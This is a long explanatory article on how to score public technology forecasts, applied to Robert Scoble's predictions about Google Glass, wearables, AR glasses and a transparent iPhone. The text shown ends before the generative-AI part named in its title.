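# Robert Scoble's technology forecasts, from Google Glass to generative AI

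## Who Robert Scoble is and how a forecaster's record is judged

Robert Scoble (born 1965) is an American blogger, author and technology evangelist, meaning that he promotes new technology to users and developers, often while paid by a company. He made his name in the early 2000s with a blog called Scobleizer and has since forecast which products will matter next. His subjects have changed with the industry, from web services and Google Glass to augmented and virtual reality, and more recently to AI and robots.

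For most of that time his employers had something to promote. Microsoft employed him as an evangelist from June 2003 to June 2006, and The Economist judged in 2005 that he had made the company look a little less evil to independent software developers, which its regular publicists had failed to do. He then joined PodTech, a start-up, for a higher salary and stock options, and in 2008 moved to the business magazine Fast Company to present video shows. Rackspace, a hosting company, hired him in 2009. McKinney, who had Scoble on his show in 2010, noted in *Robert Scoble* that Rackspace also sponsored Building 43, the site where Scoble promoted young firms. In 2016 Scoble became entrepreneur in residence at UploadVR, a virtual reality company, and co-founded a consulting firm for augmented reality. He wrote *Naked Conversations* (2006), *Age of Context* (2013) and *The Fourth Transformation*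 (2016) with Shel Israel, and *The Infinite Retina* (2020) with Irena Cronin. He now runs the company Unaligned and posts on X, largely about AI.

An evangelist is rewarded for attention and adoption, not for getting a date right. Announcing that a product will change everything draws an audience even if the product later flops, while saying that it may find a modest market in ten years lets his employer down. His forecasts may be sincere, but a listener can learn very little from his enthusiasm until someone checks it against the record.

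### How to score a public claim

A forecast can be scored only if two strangers would agree afterwards on whether it came true, so it needs an outcome, a date and a threshold. "Smart glasses are going to be huge" doesn't clearly state any of these. An invented example that does is "At least ten million Americans will own smart glasses by the end of 2020."

Forecasters most often leave out the threshold, and this omission gives them the most room to reinterpret a prediction later. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil predicted in 1999 that by 2009 displays built into eyeglasses would project images into people's eyes. When a critic called this a miss, Kurzweil answered that some such displays existed and that he had never said they would be common. John Rennie, a former editor in chief of *Scientific American*, collected this and similar defences in *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (IEEE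 Spectrum, 2010). Kurzweil also insisted that three-dimensional chips were in common use in 2009, although a market survey from the year before had projected that they would make up only about 25% of the memory market and 6% of the rest by 2015.

Once a claim has its three parts, it can receive one of five verdicts.

| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Right | The outcome reached the threshold by the date |
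| Right direction but late | The date passed first, and the outcome came afterwards or is measurably on its way |
| Wrong | The date passed, and the outcome neither came nor is on its way |
| Not yet due | The date still lies ahead |
| Too vague to score | The outcome, date or threshold is missing, and the context does not supply it |

A "late" forecast can be off by a few months or several decades, so the delay needs to be measured. The delay ratio is the time the event took divided by the time the forecaster allowed. A forecast made in 2010 for 2015 and fulfilled in 2020 has a ratio of 10/5, or 2. If the event has not happened yet, the ratio is a lower bound that grows every year. In 2001, for example, Kurzweil wrote that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to remaining life expectancy every year. Twenty-five years later it still is not, so the ratio is at least 2.5.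 The software engineer Dan Luu, who audited Kurzweil and other futurists in 2022, found that by 2016 Kurzweil had moved the date to 2029. That was 18 years after the original deadline, although only 15 years had passed since the forecast.

For forecasts that come with a probability there is a finer measure, the Brier score. It takes the stated probability, subtracts the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), squares the difference and averages the result over all forecasts:

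Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

A lower score is better. If an event doesn't happen, a forecaster who gave it a 95% chance scores 0.95², or 0.9025, and one who gave it 60% scores 0.36. If the event had happened, they would have scored 0.0025 and 0.16. The more confident forecaster therefore does slightly better than the other when right, but much worse when wrong. Answering 50% to every question always scores 0.25, so a forecaster whose average is higher than that would have done better by answering 50% every time.

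Scoble, like most pundits, rarely attaches a probability to a claim, and a scorer who supplied one afterward would be choosing the score. If "this will happen" proves wrong, the penalty is 1.00 when the phrase is read as 100% and 0.49 when it is read as 70%. Softer wording is even harder to score. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) points out that "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 0.1 or as high as 0.9, depending on context. Claims of this kind have to be judged by the verdict and the delay ratio instead.

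### What praise is worth

Much of what an evangelist says is undated praise for a product. Such praise can still carry information, and the likelihood ratio measures how much. It is the share of later successes he praised divided by the share of later failures he praised.

In an invented example, 10 of 100 new products will succeed, so the base rate is 10%. One forecaster praises 90% of the successes and 70% of the failures, which gives him a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29. He has praised 9 successes and 63 failures, so his praise raises a listener's estimate of a product's chance of success from 10% to 9 in 72, or 12.5%.

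A second forecaster praises 60% of the successes but only 10% of the failures, a ratio of 6. She therefore praises 6 successes and 9 failures, so 40% of the products she praises succeed. Although she misses four of the ten successes, she is a far more useful guide than the first forecaster. He can sound more impressive on stage, though, because he can truthfully say that he spotted nine of the ten.

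Metacast's podcast listing *Robert Scoble, Unaligned Founder/CEO on Spatial AI & Robotics* describes Scoble's blog as the first to spotlight Tesla. Even if that is accurate, it is only one success, and his success rate also depends on how many of the other companies he spotlighted did not succeed.

### Fame, boldness and accuracy

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist now at the University of Pennsylvania, tested how well experts forecast and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. He followed 284 experts from politics, universities, business and journalism for about twenty years and had analysed more than 82,000 predictions by 2003, according to WNYC Studios' *The guessing game*. For each question, the experts divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. Collins, in *Expert Political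 judgment*, explains that Tetlock scored them on calibration (how closely their stated confidence matched how often the events happened) and discrimination (how well they separated events that happened from events that did not). The experts barely beat a rule that gave each outcome a one-in-three chance.

Overconfidence was a large part of the trouble. Tetlock said in Knowledge at Wharton's interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* that when experts were 90% sure of something, it happened about 70% of the time. Forecasts of 90% on events that occur 70% of the time average a Brier score of 0.25, the same as answering 50% to everything. The experts would have had a better score, 0.21, if they had said 70%.

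The better forecasters differed from the worse in how they thought. Tetlock used "hedgehogs" for experts who applied one big idea to everything, and "foxes" for those who drew on many sources and doubted grand theories. Foxes did better on both measures. When events went against them, foxes also shifted their beliefs more, by about 59% of the amount required by probability theory, compared with 19% for hedgehogs.

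Famous experts tended to have the hedgehog style. In *Everybody's an Expert*, his New Yorker review of Tetlock's book, Menand reported that experts in demand were more overconfident than their obscure colleagues. Dan Gardner, who later wrote a book with Tetlock, goes further in *Clear, confident and wrong*, stating that the more famous an expert is, the less accurate he is. The data support that rule only modestly. In the passage of Tetlock's book that Stafforini reproduces in *Balance foxes and hedgehogs*, experts who weighed both sides were less overconfident (a correlation of 0.37) and less in the limelight (0.28). A correlation of 0.28 accounts for about 8% of the variation between people. Tetlock also thought that cause ran both ways, since journalists and confident experts seek each other out. Scoble's large following is therefore a reason to look up his record, but only weak evidence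 of what the record will show.

Tetlock's finding about optimists is the closest to an evangelist's case. He wrote in *The problem with punditry* that between 1985 and 2005, "boomsters" gave an average probability of 65% to rosy ten-year scenarios that came true 15% of the time. If every one of those forecasts had been exactly 65%, their Brier score would be about 0.38, much worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. These forecasts were about stock markets and world politics, and consumer technology may behave differently. However, Tetlock said in the Wharton interview that people generally expect too much change in the short term and too little in the long term. A technology forecaster with this habit would repeatedly get the direction of change right but expect it too soon.

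Correctly predicting an extreme event that nobody else saw coming can indicate poor judgement. Jerker Denrell of Warwick Business School and Christina Fang of New York University showed this in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), using a formal model, two laboratory experiments and data from a Wall Street Journal survey of economists. Extreme outcomes are rare, so people who weigh all the evidence seldom predict them. As Fang explains in NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, people who overreact to a single signal predict them often and are occasionally right.

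In a hypothetical group of 100 forecasters, 80 are careful, and each has a 5% chance of calling a boom in the year it comes. The other 20 are reckless and predict a boom every other year regardless of the evidence. When the boom comes, about 4 careful and 10 reckless forecasters will have called it. Anyone who picks a guru from those 14 will probably pick a reckless one.

The survey data, which covered three years of interest rate and inflation forecasts, fit this account. Denrell's *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (2013) reports that the analyst with the most correct extreme forecasts, six, had the worst overall accuracy, missing by 41.5% on average, against 17.4% for the others. Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky* recounts that another forecaster, Sung Won Sohn, ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two periods before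 he correctly predicted high inflation against the consensus. He made that forecast after visiting a California jeans maker that could not keep up with demand for its $250 jeans.

The sample is small. A contributor to the investment blog Daily Speculations criticized the study for using data only from mid-2002 to mid-2005, and the most striking figure describes a single analyst. But the argument from the model does not depend on that analyst, and if anything it applies more strongly to people who depend on an audience. Denrell chose the Wall Street Journal forecasters because they had no incentive to be optimistic, whereas a television pundit gains viewers by making an outrageous prediction.

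### Futurists, graded by themselves and by others

Kurzweil's record shows how far a forecaster's own grading can differ from a stranger's. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described life in 2009. When a blogger suggested in early 2010 that seven of its predictions looked wrong, Kurzweil replied that the book contained 108. He graded 89 of them "entirely correct" and 13 "essentially correct", meaning they would come true within a few years. Another 3 were partly correct, 2 were about ten years off and 1 was wrong. Counting the first two groups as correct gives a success rate of 94.4%.

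Rennie could not see how that tally accounted for the book's predictions of self-piloting cars, intelligent highways and sharp reductions in cancer. He also questioned how much credit Kurzweil deserved for the forecasts that did come true. Kurzweil's admirers often cite his 1990 forecast that society would use computer networks for everyday business. But by 1987 the French were already using almost three million free, state-issued Minitel terminals to look up phone numbers and chat with strangers. Forecasts of things that already exist somewhere often come true.

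A second favourable figure, 86%, comes from a list of 147 predictions on Wikipedia, of which Kurzweil's business partner Peter Diamandis counted 115 as correct and 12 as essentially correct. Luu scored the same list at 7%. This list is different from the list of 108, so the 7% does not directly contradict the 94.4%. The gap between 86% and 7% is too large to come from plausible disputes about the facts. It comes from the marking rules, especially whether a prediction counts as correct if something roughly like it eventually happens.

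Luu took his subjects from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, to avoid choosing people whose failures he already knew, and kept those with predictions old enough to check. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3% on roughly the first half of his 1997 book, or 6% if a prediction that earned half credit is given full credit. Luu did not count Kaku's statements that something "may" happen. Patrick Dixon, a business speaker, did best at 10%. John Naisbitt, who wrote *Megatrends*, and Alvin Toffler, who wrote *Future Shock*, were mostly too vague to score.

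For contrast, Luu added people he remembered as good forecasters. Steve Yegge, a programmer, published nine predictions about his own industry in 2004. He got 4.5 right as written, and seven or eight with credit for the right direction. The economist Bryan Caplan reported winning all 23 of his settled bets, largely by taking the safe side when other people offered foolish ones. That record is real, but no one will ever learn of a big change from such bets before it is nearly certain.

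These percentages come from one strict grader, and the comparison group is small and hand-picked, as Luu admits. His account of what went wrong is probably more useful than the exact scores. The weak forecasters applied one or two big ideas to every subject, knew each subject only superficially, and never reviewed their misses. Yegge, by comparison, thought Luu and his readers had graded him too generously. Luu attributes the good records he found to deep knowledge of a field. He partly disagrees here with Tetlock, who found that experts forecast no better inside their own field than outside it. The disagreement matters for Scoble because he has had unusual access to companies and their founders. His admirers could fairly ask whether that access gave him the kind of knowledge Yegge had or only let him see more demonstrations that impressed him.

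Luu also describes how a forecaster with a poor record can gain a good reputation. At 4% accuracy, a person who makes 500 predictions can list the 20 correct ones on a website, and hardly anyone will count the other 480.

### Sceptics need the same test

In Tetlock's data, the pessimists, or "doomsters," forecast less accurately than the optimistic "boomsters." Doomsters gave an average probability of 70% to bleak scenarios that came true 12% of the time, so believing an enthusiast's critics is not necessarily the safer course.

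In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* (2026), Luu audited the predictions of Zitron, whom he calls the most widely cited AI sceptic he has seen. In a talk in November 2024, Zitron described Meta as a dying company. Meta's revenue rose from $135 billion in 2023 to $165 billion in 2024 and $201 billion in 2025, and its operating profit also rose every year. Zitron also said that Google's chief executive should lose his job for forecasting that the company's Gemini assistant would have 500 million users by the end of the year, but Gemini reached 750 million.

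Zitron gave no probabilities, but wording like that implies near certainty. Even if it means only 99% confidence, one miss scores 0.98 on the Brier scale, where 1 is the worst possible score. Luu, who attaches a confidence level to his own forecasts, argues that a calibrated person should almost never be wrong about claims worded this strongly, but Zitron was wrong repeatedly.

Luu's audit also excluded a prediction that could not fail. Zitron had written that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money. Critics on Reddit marked this as a miss because OpenAI survived. Luu read the original post and saw that OpenAI had raised the money, but left the prediction out because a company that spends more than it earns must do one or the other, so neither outcome is evidence of a forecaster's accuracy.

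Luu has no patience with Zitron, and he chose the predictions informally. He asked ChatGPT to list Zitron's predictions without favouring hits or misses, read the posts it linked to, and dropped any predictions that were unfalsifiable or empty. He expected his article to contain errors, and he corrected one after a reader pointed out that he had probably misidentified the OpenAI model Zitron meant. But the Meta and Gemini cases rest on published company figures, so they do not depend on his attitude toward Zitron.

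Zitron's defenders say he is just early, an excuse that optimists also use. According to Luu, futurists can say that a quarter of what they foresaw did happen and merely took two to twenty times longer than they expected. Delays that long make the forecasts sound much less successful. Zitron eventually wrote that it "isn't super useful to attach things to time", and Luu noticed that he made fewer checkable claims from then on.

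### Limits of any audit of Scoble

No complete archive of Scoble's forecasts exists. They are spread across four books and more than twenty years of blog posts, video shows, conference talks, podcasts and social media posts, and his blog has had several web addresses. He or the platforms have deleted some of this material, and some disappeared along with the services that hosted it. The books survive intact and are the fairest sample, although a book written to sell a thesis is not a random selection of its author's opinions.

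Journalists quoted his boldest lines, such as those in his 2013 review of Google Glass, and had no reason to record milder judgments, such as that a product was decent but overpriced. This probably makes him look more extreme than he was. The loss of old posts may well make his record look better, since people have little reason to preserve their praise for a start-up that closed within a year. Nobody knows how large either effect is, so readers cannot assume that the two cancel out.

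The gaps in the record rule out some of the measures above. A likelihood ratio requires the number of failures he praised, which the record lacks, and an overall percentage of correct forecasts would mostly reflect which forecasts happened to survive. But anyone can still assign a verdict and a delay ratio to an individual claim when his words, their date and the later sales figures or product launches are all on record, and a reader who disagrees can check the working.

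## Web services and Google Glass, 2006 to 2015

Scoble's early forecasts ranged from very cautious to very bold. At the Metaverse Roadmap Summit in May 2006, an interviewer asked him which technology would most affect everyday life over the next ten years. He gave no forecast that can be scored. In Elon University's transcript, he wondered about radio tags under the skin and humanoid robots but said, "I can't predict where that's going."

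In August 2007 he predicted that three newer services would beat Google in search within four years: Mahalo, where human editors compiled the results; Techmeme, which ranked news by the links between blogs; and Facebook. He thought marketers would struggle to manipulate results that depended on editors or friends, and that Google could not adapt. Danny Sullivan, a search journalist, replied in Search Engine Land's *The Promise & Reality Of Mixing The Social Graph With Search Engines* that Eurekster and Yahoo had already tried search shaped by friends, with little success. Onotech's *Mahalo, Techmeme, Facebook, Google, Scoble* (2007) objected that marketers could game all of these services.

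Google still handled 64.8% of US searches in August 2011, according to Comscore (2011). Mahalo had come to depend on ranking well in search engines, and Nieman Lab (2014) reports that the company suffered when Google changed its ranking system.

Scoble (2009) was more careful two years later. In *Exploring the 2010 web*, a post on his own blog, he guessed that businesses might take until 2015 to embrace a web of instant updates, but he did not say how to measure adoption.

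### The Glass review of April 2013

Google Glass was a computer worn like glasses, with a camera, touchpad, voice control and a small display above one eye. It showed messages, directions and search results. Google announced it in April 2012 and promoted it that June with skydivers wearing prototypes, who jumped from an airship and streamed video as they fell towards the company's developer conference. The first buyers, whom Google called Explorers, paid $1,500 and began receiving their devices in April 2013.

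Scoble was among them. He told HuffPost that he had paid for his own pair, owned no Google stock and was not on Google's payroll. But his employer, Rackspace, hoped to profit from devices that send data over the internet, and had published a survey on people's attitudes to them.

After two weeks he posted a review on Google+, Google's social network. ETCentric's *Scoble Praises Google Glass* (2013) summarizes the review, in which he said he would "never live a day" without Glass or a competitor and called it the most interesting new product since the iPhone. He compared it to the Apple II computer he had unboxed with his father in 1977, which was expensive and did little but kept improving. He wrote that Glass's success "totally depends on price" and that Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, would have a "major hit" if he could get the price down to $200.

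Scoble based the price claim on shows of hands at five talks he gave while wearing Glass. At the end of each, he asked who would buy it. A few hands went up at $500, and at $200 "literally every hand went up." Students and older audiences responded the same way. He had also let hundreds of people try the device, and nearly all reacted with delight.

A show of hands is weak evidence that people would buy Glass, let alone keep wearing it. Raising a hand doesn't commit anyone to buying, and the speaker and neighbours can see who does it. These audiences had just watched an enthusiast use the device on stage while it was still a novelty, and they had no experience of charging it every day or wearing it to dinner. A price cut from $1,500 to $200 also sounds like a bargain for any product, and the question left no room for objections other than price. Even honest answers could not distinguish people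 who would wear Glass every day from people who would stop after a week.

In May 2013 the pollster YouGov surveyed 1,000 American smartphone owners for BiTE Interactive, an app developer, and found much less interest in Glass than the show of hands had suggested. HuffPost reported that 10% would buy Glass and use it regularly if they could afford it, while 38% would not buy or wear it even at a price within their budget. BGR pointed out that 10% of American smartphone owners was about 13.6 million people, which would have been a remarkable market for such a strange device. Scoble could have been badly wrong about the show of hands and still right that Glass would be a hit. But the 10% were only stating an intention. Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Smart Glasses and Watches* (2013) described a survey of British and American consumers that autumn, in which 39% found smart glasses appealing but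 only 16% intended to buy a pair.

### One hundred sensors

A couple of months after the review, Scoble told IBTimes UK, "In five years you're going to be wearing 100 sensors." He predicted that billions of people would do so, with another 30 or 40 sensors in the home.

At the time, only 6% of people in the UK and US owned any wearable device, according to the autumn survey. GSMA, the mobile operators' association, later cited YouGov figures that showed ownership rising from 2% to 6% during 2014, with 13% expected by the end of 2015. Ownership grew fast, but most of these devices were single watches or fitness bands. Even someone who owned a phone, a watch and wireless earphones in 2018 carried perhaps a few dozen sensors on a generous count. Scoble was therefore wrong about the number of sensors, which was the bold part of his forecast. He was right that people would wear more of them, but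 that took little foresight because fitness bands were already on sale in 2013.

In the same interview he said that Glass would start "20 years of wearables" and that nobody would fully understand its meaning until those years had passed. This forecast is much safer than the first because it could hold even if Glass itself failed, and it cannot be judged until 2033. MyNorthwest's *The most revolutionary tech device since the first iPhone* also reported his undated prediction that wearable computers would overtake smartphones.

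### From "life-changing" to "doomed"

At the start of January 2014, Scoble announced on Google+ that Glass was doomed, at least for that year. *10 Reasons Why Google Glass Is Doomed* (Scoble, 2014), the version republished by the magazine Entrepreneur, set out a new timetable. Scoble had heard that Google could not get the price below $500 in 2014. He expected the market to "really" show up in 2016, when Glass would cost under $300 and have gone through another revision or two. He was "quite convinced" that Glass would be a big deal with lots of competitors by 2020, and he advised Google to tell the public that it was building a product for that year.

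Scoble based his criticisms on eight months of use. Glass recorded video for only 45 minutes before the battery ran out, and it got very hot. He could not see his photos on his phone until he plugged Glass in and connected it to wifi. It had few apps, no store to distribute them and an interface that could not have handled many more. It showed him irrelevant tweets while he was on stage. Buyers needed a fitting and some training, which kept the price up. He had also noticed that Google employees rarely wore theirs any more, and he admitted that "even I don't want to wear them around." He still loved the device, though, and planned to take it to a trade show the following week.

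Much of this was already common knowledge. Rosenbaum (2014), in *Scoble on Glass*, wrote that his site had recently covered most of the same failings. Business Insider's analysts had also chosen the 2016 date, according to its article *Early Google Glass Adopter Says The Product Is 'Doomed' In 2014*. But Scoble was probably the product's best-known fan, so he had more to lose than other critics by admitting its faults.

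After Page gave a TED talk without wearing Glass, Scoble wrote that he was "starting to be very skeptical" that Google would stick with it. In BGR's *Top Google Glass Fan Fears Google Is Getting Ready To Dump His Favorite Headset*, a Google spokesperson replied that the company had shipped nine software updates and three hardware updates in ten months. The article called it unlikely that Google would drop Glass altogether. Google stopped selling Glass to consumers within a year, so Scoble's doubts proved more accurate than the article's prediction.

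By spring 2014 he was telling readers why he no longer liked Glass. RealityPrime's *Scoble Tempers Glass* reproduces his complaints, which were mostly about the launch. Google had introduced Glass with "WAY too much fanfare" and then turned secretive. Developers had waited 18 months for the tools to write apps, and the price was still $1,500 after two years. He thought Google should have started quietly with specialised uses such as surgery and moved to broader uses later.

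### How Glass ended

Google never released the finished consumer version that Scoble had expected in 2014, but it opened sales of the prototype to the American public that spring and to British buyers in June. In November, Fortune's *Google Glass future clouded as some early believers lose faith* (2014) reported that tens of thousands of people were using Glass in the consumer pilot programme and that the full launch had slipped to 2015. When Google closed the Explorer programme in January 2015, it told customers that it was ready to "learn how to run," according to DW's *Google to stop consumer sales of Glass* (2015).

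Astro Teller, who ran the Google X laboratory where Glass began, explained the failure at the South by Southwest conference two months later. Geier (2015) quotes him saying that Google had "allowed, and sometimes even encouraged, too much attention to the program." VOA News reports that he also admitted the company had not made clear enough that Glass was a prototype. Scoble had written nearly the same thing a year earlier. Teller also named battery life as a major challenge, which Scoble had listed among Glass's faults. According to Colt's *Google knew Glass 'wasn't even close to ready'*, a former employee told The New York Times that the team had known before the release that Glass was not ready, but that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin pushed ahead.

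Scoble did much worse on privacy and social acceptance. In 2013 he called worries about Glass's camera "totally misplaced," because a wearer has to look straight at someone to photograph them. His review mentioned only one negative reaction, from a man in an audience, and in January 2014 he still wrote that the camera "isn't that scary" once people have the device. The people he heard from were an unusual sample, largely those who had come over to try it on. Pollfish's *Watch the GLASS* (2013) found that more than 35% of respondents would feel uncomfortable sitting near someone wearing Glass.

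Teller's view of privacy partly supports Scoble. Hatmaker's *Google explains why and how Glass failed* reports that Teller calls society's concerns legitimate but describes Glass as "a rounding error" on the number of cameras already in people's lives. Scoble may have been right about how much Glass threatened privacy, but he misjudged how threatened people would feel, which matters more to a sales forecast.

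Google continued to sell Glass to businesses, much as Scoble had recommended, and released an improved Enterprise Edition in 2017 after trials in factories. One customer, the farm machinery maker AGCO, cut production time on some equipment by up to 25%, according to PhoneArena's *Google stops sales of Google Glass to businesses* (2023). Google ended sales of this version too, on 15 March 2023, and support that September. It gave no reason in its *Glass Enterprise Edition Announcement FAQ* (2023). CRN's *New Reality* (2023) describes the decision as one of the cuts that several companies were making to similar divisions in an uncertain economy. The causes of the consumer version's failure therefore don't necessarily explain why Google stopped selling Glass to businesses.

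### Did price decide it?

Google never tested Scoble's main claim, that Glass would be a hit at $200. The consumer device stayed at $1,500, and the second Enterprise Edition cost $999. When he made the forecast, 9to5Google's *Prominent technologist can’t imagine life without Google Glass* expressed doubt that Google could sell the device for $200 in the near future without the kind of subsidy phones had.

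Price plausibly mattered a great deal. In a survey of 130 people that Imperial College London described, price influenced the choice of wearable devices more than privacy did. A low price might also have solved other problems indirectly. Scoble wrote in January 2014 that professional developers were holding back because they saw almost no market, and a few million owners would have created one.

But Scoble overstated the role of price when he wrote that success depended "totally" on it. In the Pollfish survey, 27% of the reasons for not buying Glass concerned its price, 28% its looks, 20.6% its lack of usefulness, 18.6% privacy and 5.4% the battery. If each person gave one reason, nearly three-quarters had a main objection other than price. In the YouGov survey, which set affordability aside, 45% thought Glass would be too awkward or irritating to wear and 44% found none of its features appealing.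 The Conversation's *Google Glass finally cracks* cites another study in which 72% of people said they would not wear it because of privacy concerns.

The problems Scoble listed in January 2014 also weaken his argument about price, since a $200 Glass would have overheated and run out of power just as quickly. Smart glasses priced at around $300 did sell well in the 2020s, but they also looked like ordinary sunglasses, so their success does not show how well a cheaper Glass would have sold.

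### The shower photograph

On 28 April 2013, a day or so after the review, Scoble posted a photograph of himself in the shower, apparently naked, open-mouthed and wearing Glass. He told ABC News (*Google Glass Takes On Shower Test*, 2013) that he had staged the picture and that his wife had taken it. He wanted to show that the device could survive water, and he thought the picture would be a "hot talking point." Google's instructions warned owners to keep Glass away from liquids.

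The picture spread quickly, and within days Fortune's *This is not the brand ambassador Google is looking for* (2013) predicted that it would not help Google. Almost two years later, the photograph illustrated Saarinen's (2015) report on the end of sales, *Google stops making and selling Glass*. People joked that Scoble had killed Glass by himself, and the joke made the headline of Carson (2016), *The guy who ruined Google Glass with a shower selfie*. In the article, Carson reports that Page told Scoble he "didn't appreciate" the picture, but lists battery life, privacy and an uncool reputation as the product's problems and concedes that it is hard to tell how much the photograph contributed to that reputation.

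The joke about Scoble's shower photograph greatly overstates his influence on Glass's failure, though the photograph may have contributed. YouGov reported a few weeks later that 45% thought Glass awkward or irritating, and without an earlier survey for comparison, nobody can rule out an effect. But the photograph was not responsible for Glass's price, its battery life or Google's decision to release a prototype that its own engineers considered unready. Glass also made people look odd and pointed a camera at strangers long before Scoble wore it in the shower.

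BuzzFeed News' *This Photo Of A Man Showering With Google Glass Will Haunt You* (2013) called Scoble "an indiscriminate evangelist" who embraced almost any new technology. If that was fair, his rare criticism in 2014 was much more informative than his praise in April 2013.

### The forecasts scored

Three of the verdicts below need explanation. "Doomed" is vague, but Scoble made clear that he meant Glass would not sell in large numbers in 2014, and it did not. This was a fairly safe forecast about a $1,500 prototype. His forecast for 2016 was about Glass itself, so it counts as wrong, although a reader who applies it to all smart glasses could call it late. His forecast for 2020 included competitors, so it covers all smart glasses, which began to sell in the millions only in the mid-2020s. Its delay ratio uses 2025 as the year of arrival, 11 years after a forecast that allowed six. All the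 ratios use calendar years, and those marked "at least" run to 2026.

| Claim | Date | Deadline | Outcome | Verdict | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implanted chips and robots may change everyday life | May 2006 | About 2016 to 2021 | He named no measurable outcome | Too vague to score | None |
| Mahalo, Techmeme and Facebook will beat Google in search | August 2007 | 2011 | Google had 64.8% of US searches | Wrong | At least 4.8 |
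| Businesses might take until 2015 to embrace the real-time web | May 2009 | 2015 | He gave no measure of adoption | Too vague to score | None |
| He will never live a day without Glass or a competitor | April 2013 | Every day from then on | He did not want to wear it around by January 2014 | Wrong | None |
| Glass will be a major hit at $200 | April 2013 | None | Google never sold it at that price | Too vague to score | None |
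| People will wear 100 sensors | Mid-2013 | 2018 | Most owners of wearables had one or two devices | Wrong | At least 2.6 |
| Wearable computers will overtake smartphones | 2013 | None | He gave no date or measure | Too vague to score | None |
| Glass is doomed in 2014 | January 2014 | End of 2014 | It had tens of thousands of users, and consumer sales ended in January 2015 | Right | 1 |
| The market for Glass will arrive once it costs under $300 | January 2014 | 2016 | Google had left the consumer market and never reached that price | Wrong | At least 6 |
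| Smart glasses will be a big deal with lots of competitors | January 2014 | 2020 | Large sales came in the mid-2020s | Right direction but late | About 1.8 |

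## Augmented and virtual reality, 2016 to 2026

After Google Glass, Scoble turned to more ambitious devices for augmented reality (AR) and virtual reality (VR). AR places digital images over a view of the real world, while VR replaces that view with a headset display. In early 2016 he tried AR glasses made by Meta, a start-up unconnected with Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021. In Voices of VR's *Robert Scoble's Mind was Blown by the Meta AR Glasses*, he told the host that his life was now divided into the time before and after the demonstration. By the end of the year he had joined a VR company and finished a book on the subject.

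### The Fourth Transformation

In the book, published in December 2016, Scoble and Shel Israel argued that glasses would become the next main way to use computers. Scoble told LSE Business Review in May 2017 that early personal computers required typed commands, Windows made them easier to learn, and touchscreens made them easier still, with each change bringing in more people. He argued that glasses would go further because they work the way the physical world does. He gave the example of a four-year-old visitor to his house who had seen VR on YouTube and started using it unprompted, since she already knew how to pick things up.

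This is a good argument that people could learn to use glasses, but a weaker one that they would wear them all day in place of a phone, since four-year-olds also learn to use phones quickly.

*'Fourth Transformation' book review* (Lasica, 2016) lists several of the authors' dated predictions. By 2025, more people would use "mixed-reality" glasses, which make digital objects appear to sit in the real room, than phones. Shoppers would be "overwhelmingly in headsets" by the same year, and only the elderly would still use phones. Within five years, films not made for VR would survive only in minor categories such as documentaries. VRROOM's *AR And AI Will Generate A Second Big Bang* also reports the authors' prediction that billions of people would have such glasses by 2025.

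At a start-up conference on 14 November 2016, Scoble told the audience that everybody in the room would be wearing smart glasses within two years. A few minutes later he shortened that to "12 months or less."

Lasica gave the book five stars but doubted much of it. He offered to bet against the claim about films and expected a burst of early buyers, then a long wait for everyone else. He also complained that the authors had not acknowledged earlier misses. In their previous book, they had predicted that Google would sell at least 100 million pairs of Glass by 2016 to 2018. But even Lasica found the shopping forecast reasonable for the United States, so the authors were not alone in their optimism.

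All of these dates have passed, and none of the forecasts came true.

### The transparent iPhone

Scoble made his most famous AR forecast while he was preparing to sell the book. On 24 October 2016 he announced on Facebook that the next iPhone would be a clear piece of glass. In the reprint, *Apple 2017*, he says several sources had confirmed it. Owners would slide the phone into an eye-tracking headset, and it would place holograms over the real world, as Microsoft's HoloLens headset did. The battery and antennas would sit around the edges of the screen, and most of the chips in a strip at the bottom. A depth sensor from PrimeSense, an Israeli company that Apple had bought, would map the surroundings.

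He expected all this by the end of 2017 and thought the phone would sell 60 million units in its first weekend. He was also "quite convinced" that most people would be wearing mixed-reality glasses in three to four years.

Scoble conceded in the post that the story might turn out to be entirely false. He and a colleague at UploadVR had agreed that the company's site would not report it until they had more proof, such as photographs or a source inside Apple. He published it himself because he could take more risks with his own reputation. In the same post he advertised the book and offered his and Israel's services as consultants on the coming change. Readers had good reason to treat the story as a rumour, although Scoble wrote as if it were much more certain.

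Gruber (2016), who writes about Apple, answered the same day. He told readers to look at the size of the battery in an iPhone 7 and said that Apple would need a time machine to borrow technology from about 2035. The Next Web's *Apple patent lends credibility to Scoble's see-through iPhone scoop* (2016) supported Scoble's claim, citing a 2014 Apple patent for a device with a glass enclosure. But the patent did not resolve Gruber's objection, because a glass case that lets radio waves through can still contain an opaque battery.

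In a second forecast early in 2017, Scoble said that Apple and the lens maker Carl Zeiss would release AR glasses that year, but no such glasses appeared. He had insisted that his sources came from "the highest level" of Apple, according to PhoneArena's *More talk surfaces about a 2017 launch of AR glasses from Apple*.

Apple introduced the iPhone X in September 2017. The phone was opaque and did not fit into a headset, and Apple gave AR only one short demonstration. Scoble posted a long list of his errors the same day, much of which survives in Josh Bernoff's *Robert Scoble was wrong about iPhone X*. "In almost all ways was I wrong," Scoble wrote. His forecast of two depth sensors came closest to correct: the phone had one, which Apple used mainly to unlock it by recognising the owner's face.

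His explanation was that he had "over indexed," or put too much weight, on several kinds of evidence:

- the founders of PrimeSense and Metaio, an AR company that Apple had also bought
- pressure on Apple from Samsung, Microsoft and Huawei
- public remarks by Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, about the importance of AR
- the passion of people who were building AR and VR products

He also realized that what his sources told him had fitted his worldview "too tightly," and that Apple felt little pressure to offer the technology because most people had never tried it.

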